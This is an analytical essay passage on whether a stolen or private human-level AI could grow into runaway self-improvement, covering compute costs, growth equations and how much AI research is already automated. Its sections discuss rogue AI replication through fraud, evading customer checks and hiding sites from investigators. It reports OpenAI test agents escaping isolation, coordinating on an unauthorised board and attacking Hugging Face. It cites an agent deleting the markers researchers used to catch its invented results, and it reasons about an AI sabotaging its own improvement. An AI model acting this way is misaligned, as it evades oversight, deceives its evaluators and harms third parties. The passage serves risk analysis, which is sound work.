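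The people with the most chips have since gone much further. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a larger budget and how much from a better AI. A private holder would lack both advantages at first.

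These budgets will shrink. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a September 2026 estimate of a factor of 13 a year since 2023. At a factor of 13, work that costs $220,000 today would cost $17,000 in a year and $1,300 in two. At a factor of 5, it would cost $8,800 after two years. Some of the fall comes from newer chips and competition between sellers, neither of which speeds up a server the holder already owns.

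### Earning money and renting chips

A holder who needs more than one server can use the first to earn money for more. Suppose each of the 28 AI copies running on it earned $20 an hour doing office work or programming over the internet. Together they would earn $560 an hour, enough to buy a second server after 22 days.

That wage is plausible only while human-level AI is scarce. Under a cap it would be on sale everywhere, and customers would have no reason to pay more for a stranger's copy than they pay Mistral or OpenAI. At Mistral's present prices the server would earn $24 an hour, so saving for a second one would take about 17 months, even before the electricity bill. Competition could push the price lower still, since SemiAnalysis' figure of 35 cents per million tokens implies that a large company that owns its chips can run the same server for about $10 an hour. Epoch AI expects the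 chips now under construction to support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asks whether there will be work for them all. Holders who want to grow quickly would need a skill that the legal AIs lack, or a line of work that the legal AIs' owners forbid.

A holder could rent servers instead of saving up to buy them. Thunder Compute advertises servers able to run Kimi K2.6 from $1.09 an hour. If that price is per chip, as is usual in the trade, eight chips cost about $9 an hour, or $6,400 a month. The holder could rent one server for a month to try out an idea, or a hundred for a few days.

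A private copy might earn more from crime than from honest work. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, studied AIs that operate and multiply outside anyone's control. Much of its reasoning also applies to an AI with a human holder. METR found no decisive barrier to uncontrolled AIs growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people. It estimated that they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market for one kind of fraud, in which criminals pose by email as a company's manager or supplier. To get more computing power, they might set up companies to get past basic customer checks, or buy gaming cards in shops. METR estimated that such cards make up about a tenth of the world's computing power for inference.

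With $200 million, a holder could buy 667 servers of the kind described above, enough to run nearly 19,000 copies, which is within METR's range. The servers would contain more than 5,000 H100s, which could perform about as many operations in a month as Epoch believes went into training Kimi K2.5. The holder could therefore also train a large new model.

The 5 per cent share is the weak point in the estimate. METR chose it to show what a modest share of an existing criminal market would be worth, and did not demonstrate that an AI could win that share. An AI taking that much from companies would compete with human criminals, and its victims would tighten their payment rules. In a capped world, the victims would also have human-level AIs checking their invoices. METR may also have underestimated identity checks as an obstacle for the AIs of that time, since the models in AISI's RepliBench tests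 had trouble with them. A human-level AI would presumably do better, and a human holder can show a passport. Barnett, writing in 2026, still cites METR's analysis as a reason to expect that future AIs could obtain computing power without human help.

### Using other people's computers

A holder could also break into other people's machines. Home computers are the easiest to find, but they are poorly suited to running a large model. An RTX 5090 has room for about 23 gigabytes of weights after subtracting Epoch's allowances for working memory, so the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would have to be spread over 25 of them. Each token would have to pass through all 25 in turn, and if each step over the internet took 30 milliseconds, a copy would write little more than one token a second, compared with 31 on the server. The 25 machines could make up some of the loss by working on several tasks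 at once, but their owners would keep switching them off. Home computers become far more useful to an intruder once a human-level model fits on a single card.

Servers in data centres have no such problem, and AI agents have already broken into a company that runs them, Hugging Face, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from each other. A headline in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* called the attack an accident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

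METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. They were not trying to gather chips. The incident shows that agents can get into a real technology company's systems and work together in large numbers without anyone telling them to, but not that they could have kept a large model running on stolen servers for weeks. A holder who wanted computing power and told a human-level AI to do the same could expect at least as much from it.

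### Where a holder becomes visible

Nobody can identify a holder who runs a small model on one gaming card, because millions of people own such cards and each draws only a few hundred watts. An eight-chip server is easier to trace, since its seller has a record of the order. Its constant ten-kilowatt draw would stand out in a flat, but not in an office building or a small data centre. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may lack even the sales record, which makes them hard to trace through banks or suppliers. A rule that applied only to large clusters would probably not cover such a server.

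Growth through rented hardware is the easiest kind to interrupt, because the rental company knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and can cut them off at once. But running an open-weight model on a rented server is ordinary business, and a holder who does it under a real name looks like any other customer. Customer checks can exclude people already on a list and AIs with no legal identity, but to recognise a seed, the company would have to know what the model was doing.

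Earning money exposes the holder to more people. Fraud victims complain to their banks and the police, and the money has to pass through accounts before it can buy chips. The owner of stolen computing power may notice missing capacity or an unexpected bill. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and a private holder would have no reason to help find the culprit.

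Electricity use exposes only large holders. By SemiAnalysis's figures, two recent types of chip each draw about two kilowatts, including their share of the rest of the data centre. The 5,000 chips that $200 million would buy might therefore need around 10 megawatts, as much as 8,000 American homes. If the chips were all in one building, no one could hide that demand from the power company. Spread over 667 sites, it would look like the demand of 667 small businesses, and METR concluded from talks with specialists that AIs using known anonymity methods could probably hide most of their sites. Each site would still need a lease, an internet connection and somebody to install the server, and any of these could lead an investigator to the other sites.

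## How a human-level AI could improve itself or build a successor

A holder with one server can run about 28 copies of a trillion-weight AI at once. To seed self-improvement, the holder could have the copies improve their tools and instructions, train further on their own checked answers, look for more efficient methods, or train a successor from scratch. The copies could also earn or steal more chips, but that would only add copies of the same ability. A private group could own or rent enough hardware for everything except training a successor.

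### Better tools and instructions

A model by itself only continues text. To have it do a job, developers wrap it in a program called a scaffold, which gives the model instructions, runs its commands, keeps its notes and controls when it tries again. A scaffold is ordinary code, so an AI that can program can rewrite it. The AI needs a set of test tasks and enough compute to run the model on them. It can then improve the scaffold, without altering the model's weights, by proposing a change, running the new version on the tests, and keeping the change if the score goes up.

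The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues first described in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents, each a modified version of an earlier one. Over one run, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The run cost about $22,000. The holder's server, which produces inference worth $24 an hour, would need 38 days to do the same amount of work.

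Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that parts of the machine's search process stay unchanged, so it improves its agents but not all of the method that finds the improvements. AIDE2, a 2026 project by the company Weco, comes closer to improving the system that makes the improvements. It changes the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop, tests each change on separate benchmarks, and keeps those that score better. Kirgis and colleagues count AIDE2 among the cases where agents have beaten human experts.

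Much of the gain at this stage comes from catching up with existing scaffolds. The first agent in Zhang's archive had only basic tools, so there was plenty to add. Under a cap, companies would have spent years tuning scaffolds for the legal human-level AIs, and a holder who started with one of those scaffolds would find less to improve. A scaffold can help a model check its work and recover from mistakes, but the weights still limit what the model can understand. An agent's score can also rise without any real improvement. When Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop its agents from inventing the results of tools they had not run, one agent removed the markers the researchers used to detect the invented results.

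### Further training on checked answers

The copies could also change their own weights through reinforcement learning. They would attempt many problems, a checker would mark the answers, and further training would make the successful kinds of answer more likely. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a version of this method to reach superhuman strength at chess within hours by playing against itself, although it had thousands of specialised chips. The rules of chess determine who has won, so every game could be scored reliably.

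A private holder could manage the computation. One server can generate a billion tokens of answers in about 13 days. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, so training a model that uses 32 billion weights at a time on those tokens takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 17 hours on the same server. Memory is the harder limit. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 200 H100s. Researchers often avoid this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones.

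PostTrainBench tests how well an agent can improve a small language model much weaker than itself. Improving a model as capable as the agent is harder, because the agent has no extra skill to pass on and can teach the model only what the checker can confirm.

This form of self-improvement stalls where results are hard to check. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a research question is worth asking. AI reviewers might be able to judge this instead. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents wrote two research papers and had other AI instances review them. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that human experts later found. If AIs can judge research better than they can produce it, a holder could use their judgements for training, and progress might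 be quick. But both papers were bad, so the experiments cannot show whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

### More efficient methods

A seed could also look for better ways to train or run models. This work takes ideas and many small experiments, and it produces a method that anyone can use.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every model it releases. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room the starting code leaves for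 improvement, and should not be read as a real training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same code.

Others have had similar results with small models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents search for faster ways to train a copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the agents beat the human baseline. In Autoresearch, a 2026 project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model and measures the effect. In all these projects, a person chose the target and a computer could score every attempt.

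In a more open-ended example from AI safety research, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from zero, for doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, to 100 per cent, for doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, which a private holder could afford. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

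A seed on a small budget would often face the same difficulty, because it could test methods only on small models and would not know which worked on large ones. Methods for running a model more efficiently are an exception, because the holder can try them immediately on the seed itself and run more copies if they work. But these gains tend to run out. A compiler that optimises its own code runs faster but does not become better at optimising, so a second pass adds almost nothing.

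### A successor trained from scratch

A better training method helps the holder only once somebody trains a model with it. Training from scratch takes data, a method and a great deal of computing, and produces new weights that need not share the seed's limits. The table shows how long some past training runs would take on eight H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed, and on the 667 servers that $200 million would buy.

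| Model | Training compute | One server | 667 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B (2023) | 10²³ FLOP | 1 year | 13 hours |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 57 years | 1 month |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5,000 years | 7 years |

These figures cover only the final training run, not the computing that developers use for earlier experiments and failed runs. A group with one server cannot train a successor from scratch unless its seed first finds methods thousands of times more efficient. Whether research could progress that fast with so few chips is the main question about runaway growth.

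Distillation from the seed is a partial shortcut, but a student trained only on the seed's answers will probably end up as a version of the seed that takes less compute to run. To produce a more capable student, the seed would have to add information it does not already have, such as the results of checked problems or experiments.

The holder could also continue training the seed's existing weights, which takes much less compute than training a new model from scratch. A private chain of successors would therefore probably begin with modified copies of one stolen model, and a completely new model would come later, if at all.

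### Combining improvements and testing them

An AI could improve greatly without any single large improvement, because gains of different kinds can multiply. If better tools, further training and faster inference each doubled what the AI could do, it could do eight times as much. Thirty independent doublings would increase that by a factor of more than a billion, even if none made the next one easier. But real improvements are rarely independent. A scaffold that reminds the AI to check its work adds little once training has taught it to do so, and doubling the AI's speed does not help much with a problem it cannot understand.

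The seed must also find out which changes are improvements. Suppose the old version completes half of a set of hour-long tasks and the new version is one percentage point better. Detecting that difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level takes about 19,000 attempts by each version. The holder's server would need eight weeks to run them, 28 at a time. Detecting a ten-point gain takes a hundredth as many attempts, or about 14 hours. A small group can therefore recognise large improvements quickly but will miss many small ones. A developer with a thousand servers could detect the one-point gain in about two hours.

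Rare failures are harder to detect than improvements in average performance. To be 95 per cent sure that a new version fails disastrously in fewer than one in a thousand tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without such a failure. If each version builds the next without these tests, faults may accumulate.

Good tests become scarce as well. Anthropic reports that METR found Mythos Preview able to work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. An AI above human level would need test problems that no person had solved, and it would have trouble telling how hard they were. Two versions of an AI can compete directly, as chess programs do, but a win means little unless the contest measures something useful.

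An AI that builds its own replacement would have to judge whether the replacement had the right aims, and shut it down if it did not, even though the replacement might be more capable. Human developers face the same problem with AI and have not solved it. Earlier writers on self-improvement worried that a program might crash if it rewrote the code it was running. With modern AI this is a small problem compared with control, because the weights are a file and the holder can keep the old version.

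An AI with its own aims might therefore choose not to improve itself. Let *p*₁ be its chance of achieving those aims as it is, *p*₂ its chance after improvement if the aims survive the process, and *p*₃ the chance that they survive. The AI does better to stay as it is when *p*₁ is greater than *p*₂ × *p*₃. If the three chances were 30, 60 and 40 per cent, improvement would lower its prospects from 30 to 24 per cent. The AI has less reason to hold back if it expects somebody to shut it down soon, because *p*₁ is then close to zero. A human holder may order the improvement anyway, but an AI with its own aims might sabotage the work.

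### How much AI research AI already does

Today's systems show which parts of an AI researcher's work AI learns to do first, and how many chips and people it still needs. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell these systems.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let people produce about four times as much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, says METR's own research shows that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

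In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, using a six-step scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not reach the top step, full autonomy, in any area. Anthropic compiled the figures from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

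OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work by mid-August. But humans had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

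Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative to keep it from other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions suggest that Anthropic has useful knowledge about speeding up research that someone who had only its models' weights would lack.

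The most direct independent test gave a less favourable result. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of inference and additional chips for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The original researchers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

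Poor decisions weakened the agents' work. They had reasonable ideas, some close to the human authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their inference budget unused, and when reviewers criticised the research, they added caveats instead of starting again. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and companies have since released stronger models, so the result is better evidence of what agents find difficult than of how long those difficulties will last.

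Anthropic has some evidence that this judgement is improving. It asked various models what to do next at 129 points where its researchers had chosen poorly. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for a model five months older. At points where the researchers had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

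People disagree about how much this weakness matters. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. Its co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading developers' work depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, even an AI somewhat below human level might seed self-improvement, provided it had enough chips for the trial and error.

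A private holder would have much less inference compute than the leading AI companies. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of inference a day, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. The holder's server produces about $576 worth a day, roughly enough for one typical OpenAI researcher. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents work at any one time on the most-used internal platform, which would require a thousand such servers. Anthropic has also limited how much its recent models help outsiders build frontier models, according to a company document that Willison (2026) quotes, but those limits might not hold if the weights were stolen.

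Both companies also have expert staff to direct the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, and that those who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. With today's AI, a thief without research experience would be at a serious disadvantage. A human-level AI could supply that expertise itself, but it would still need chips to test its ideas. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles to research diminish.

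## Whether growth from one private copy would run away

A human-level AI could do research as well for a private holder as for a laboratory, so the main difference would be how many chips each has. How much that matters depends on how much extra research labour improves software, and on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

### A simple growth equation

Let *A* be the efficiency of the AI's software, meaning the amount of work it gets out of one chip, and let *C* be the number of chips. The AI then supplies *A* times *C* units of research labour. A simple equation for how fast the software improves is:

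growth rate of A = k × (A × C)^λ × A^(−β)

The constant *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way or making the same discovery twice. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes progress only ten times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.25, then once the software is 16 times as efficient, the same labour improves it only half as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation of this form, also with a fixed number of chips.

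Better software therefore raises the growth rate by a factor of A^λ, because it supplies more labour, and lowers it by a factor of A^β, because the easy ideas have already been found. Growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β. If the two are equal, the software improves by a steady percentage each year. If β is larger, it keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 84 per cent as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take about 6.3 times as long as the first. The end of the series gives a rough date for runaway growth, although no real software becomes infinitely efficient. Starting from A = 1, the time until then is 1 / (k × C^λ × (λ − β)), which is proportional to C^(−λ).

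### One server against a laboratory

Suppose a laboratory with 800,000 chips would reach runaway growth in one year. A holder with a single eight-chip server has one hundred-thousandth of that compute and would take 100,000^λ times as long, which is about 316 years if λ is 0.5 and about 32 years if λ is 0.3. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the laboratory's software would double in efficiency after 58 days and the holder's after 50 years.

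This is an illustration, not a forecast. The one-year figure is invented, and so are the values of λ, because historical data reveal only the ratio of λ to β, as Tadepalli points out. A low λ helps the holder in one way, because the laboratory gains little from its extra chips. But a low λ is also less likely to exceed β, and nobody's growth runs away unless it does.

Runaway growth would come much sooner if a sudden insight made the software far more efficient, if the holder gained more compute in the meantime, or if the holder could copy better methods from public research. The table gives the time it would take in each case, assuming β is half of λ.

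| Holder's situation | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One server throughout | 316 years | 32 years |
| One server, after an insight that makes the software 1,000 times as efficient | 56 years | 11 years |
| One server at first, with compute doubling every year | 14 years | 10 years |
| One server, with public research tripling efficiency every year | 16 years | 11 years |
| 667 servers throughout (about $200 million) | 12 years | 4.5 years |

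The insight helps less than one might expect, because the equation treats it like a 1,000-fold gain from ordinary progress, which makes new ideas correspondingly harder to find. If the insight also led to new ideas that were easy to find, the wait would fall to 10 years or 4.

A holder who doubled their compute every year would end up with about 12,000 servers if λ is 0.5, or 860 if it is 0.3. Twelve thousand servers draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Holders could also pool their efforts. A thousand of them with one server each, sharing every result, would take 10 years if λ is 0.5, or 4 if it is 0.3, so an online community might reach the same point much sooner than any member alone.

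Public research is the easiest source of improvements for the holder, who only has to download it. A limit on intelligence alone would not stop companies from publishing how they made their AI more efficient. The 16-year estimate assumes that efficiency keeps tripling throughout, for a gain of about 60 million times, and nobody knows whether a gain that large is possible.

### Whether each improvement pays for the next

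Economists estimate the ratio of λ to β by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. If software improves faster than effort grows, the ratio is above one, and fully automated research would accelerate. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, estimates that software efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. That gives a ratio of 1.07, but his 95 per cent range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data do not settle whether research would accelerate.

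Other estimates vary just as widely. Tadepalli's comparison of published figures lists an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought obtained from the history of computer vision. It also lists 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has already automated all of AI research, so their figure is relevant to a seed that really is at human level.

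A ratio barely above one would help a private holder little. At 1.07, with λ still at 0.5, each doubling takes about 2 per cent less time than the last, and the whole series takes 45 times as long as the first doubling instead of 6.3 times. If the first doubling takes decades, this growth would be indistinguishable from steady progress.

Tadepalli also objects to measuring research labour as a single quantity, because it implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could have matched Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own version, AI must also keep taking over tasks that still require people. Otherwise those tasks delay everything else, however cheap the automated work becomes. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, a figure he warns against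 reading as a probability. In most simulations, efficiency is the weaker of the two.

If the seed could do every research task, only the efficiency condition would still have to be met, and it holds in 56 per cent of the simulations. If the seed couldn't do some of the tasks, the holder would have to do them. Suppose one skilled researcher works with 28 copies that match a person on every task they can do. By Tadepalli's formula, the team does the work of about 27 researchers if the copies can handle nine-tenths of the tasks, but only five if they can handle half. An AI slightly below human level is therefore still a useful seed for an expert, but a thief who can't do the remaining tenth of the tasks might make no progress.

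### The compute bottleneck

So far, compute has counted only as labour, because the chips run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips for their experiments, but Tadepalli leaves this use out.

Whether this stops progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below one, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other is available. For example, the elasticity between taxi drivers and taxis is close to zero, because drivers without taxis carry no passengers. In AI research, an elasticity above one would mean that clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments.

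To estimate how easily compute can replace labour, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, they were probably using it in place of labour.

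Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent when the price of compute fell by 1 per cent relative to wages. At that elasticity, runaway growth would be possible on a fixed number of chips. But an experiment on a leading model needs more compute as leading models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of measuring its compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

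Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which estimate is right. They had only 27 yearly observations, had to fill in many wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That last assumption looks doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

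A small holder would run short of computing power for experiments early. One server would need 57 years to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. If experiments a thousandth of that size reliably predicted the full-sized result, the server could complete one every three weeks, but it could not also run the 28 copies during that time. The copies might design better experiments than people do, or learn more from small ones. Otherwise, most of their labour would be wasted.

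Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI progress would accelerate by itself, without additional people or chips. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. The calculation has three steps:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency.
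2. Multiplying efficiency by 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*) adds about 6.5 points to the index.
3. For the improvement to pay for itself, each point must therefore supply about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent, of the extra effort.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as they said in a survey, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. They also think the gain per point is rising, and don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold for self-sustaining progress. Because the threshold is a percentage, it does not depend directly on how many chips someone has. Someone with few chips and a good enough AI could cross it and still take centuries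 to make meaningful progress.

Acceleration might also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training has two parts, each responsible for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that part free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations growth spurts, and expect them where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster.

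They also describe a METR test in which agents looked for faster ways to train a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. The holder's server can do that much in a week or so, and a laboratory with 100,000 servers would not get much further by spending more on the same search. In the growth equation, λ would be close to zero. A human-level AI that ran out of ideas equally fast would not run away on anyone's hardware, though the laboratory would lose most of its advantage.

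### Progress that depends on scale

The growth equation treats a better method as equally useful in small and large training runs. The study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which supplied the factor of 2.8 a year for algorithmic progress, implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the discoveries behind that gain.

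Researchers took a small language model, removed its modern features one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same quality. Together, these features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. The researchers estimated from other studies that further innovations contributed less than another factor of 10, which puts the total gain for small models below a factor of 100.

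Most of the remaining gain came from two changes whose value grows with scale. The larger was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The other change was balancing model size better against the amount of training data. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

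If future progress follows the same pattern, a holder will benefit less from published research than a laboratory will. Based on this work, Cunningham and colleagues put the rate of software improvement at a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. If public research improves the holder's software by a factor of 1.5 each year instead of tripling it, the 16 years in the table become 35, and the 11 years become 18.

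But "small" here means far below what a private holder can run. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and extrapolated to far larger ones. Their smallest runs used about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the holder's server can do in three seconds. In a year it can do 10²³ FLOP, more than enough to benefit from the transformer. Private holders can therefore use the gains of the past decade, but future discoveries may help only in training runs too large for them.

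Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either the quality of the methods or the training compute, whichever is smaller. Once the methods are good enough for the available chips, improving them further adds no capability, so an AI with a fixed number of chips stops progressing.

They also offer a less reassuring explanation of the pattern. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they had ever more chips and wanted to use them. An AI confined to a few chips would have good reason to look for methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Far less effort has gone into finding such methods than into large models, so there is no good evidence on how many remain to be found.

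### Whether small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that small developers will eventually come close to the largest ones. It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leading company whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. For both, better chips and methods multiply the effective compute each dollar buys by 3.9 every year. A model's quality depends on its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss falls as compute rises but can't go below a fixed floor, and the closer a model gets to that floor, the less it gains from more compute.

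By their formula, if both developers start with $1,000, the gap in loss between them peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.03 after fifteen. With an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, the gap peaks after about ten years. The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model, because the cost of running one has fallen quickly.

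The calculation assumes that the small developer gets the full benefit of every new method, which later work on scale-dependent progress, also co-written by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, calls into question. The choice of measure is a more serious problem for anyone worried about runaway growth. The floor exists because human text is partly unpredictable, and an AI that predicted human text as well as possible would not necessarily be much more capable than the people who wrote it. To get past human level, a seed would have to learn from its own experience or from data it generates, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their argument applies to AIs that learn in these ways.

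Their argument therefore supports the claim that private groups will one day train their own human-level AIs. It gives little reason to expect those groups to go much further, because the diminishing returns that let them catch up would also slow anyone trying to pull ahead.

### Local growth or shared growth

Long before anyone had data on automated research, writers disagreed about whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares the question to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced, which he calls *k*. A reaction dies out if *k* is below one. The Chicago reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

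The reaction grew that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, the equivalent of *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The delay between improvements also matters. An AI can rewrite its tools at once, but new chips take months to buy, and a single training run may use decades' worth of server time.

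Yudkowsky expects a high *k* and short delays. People invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or redesign how they think. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own mind directly, so he expects it to improve much faster than civilisation has. He also argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that large gains in intelligence do not become drastically harder to find. He admits that this is a great simplification.

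A single private copy would be a weak starting point, but Yudkowsky would not expect it to stay on one server for decades. He describes an AI that buys or steals access to many times more hardware, makes the improvements immediately available to it, and is by then intelligent enough to design better technology. A smarter AI might also find ideas that no number of human-level copies would find, which a count of copies per chip leaves out. If he is right, both *C* and the benefit from each gain in *A* would grow much faster than in the worked example.

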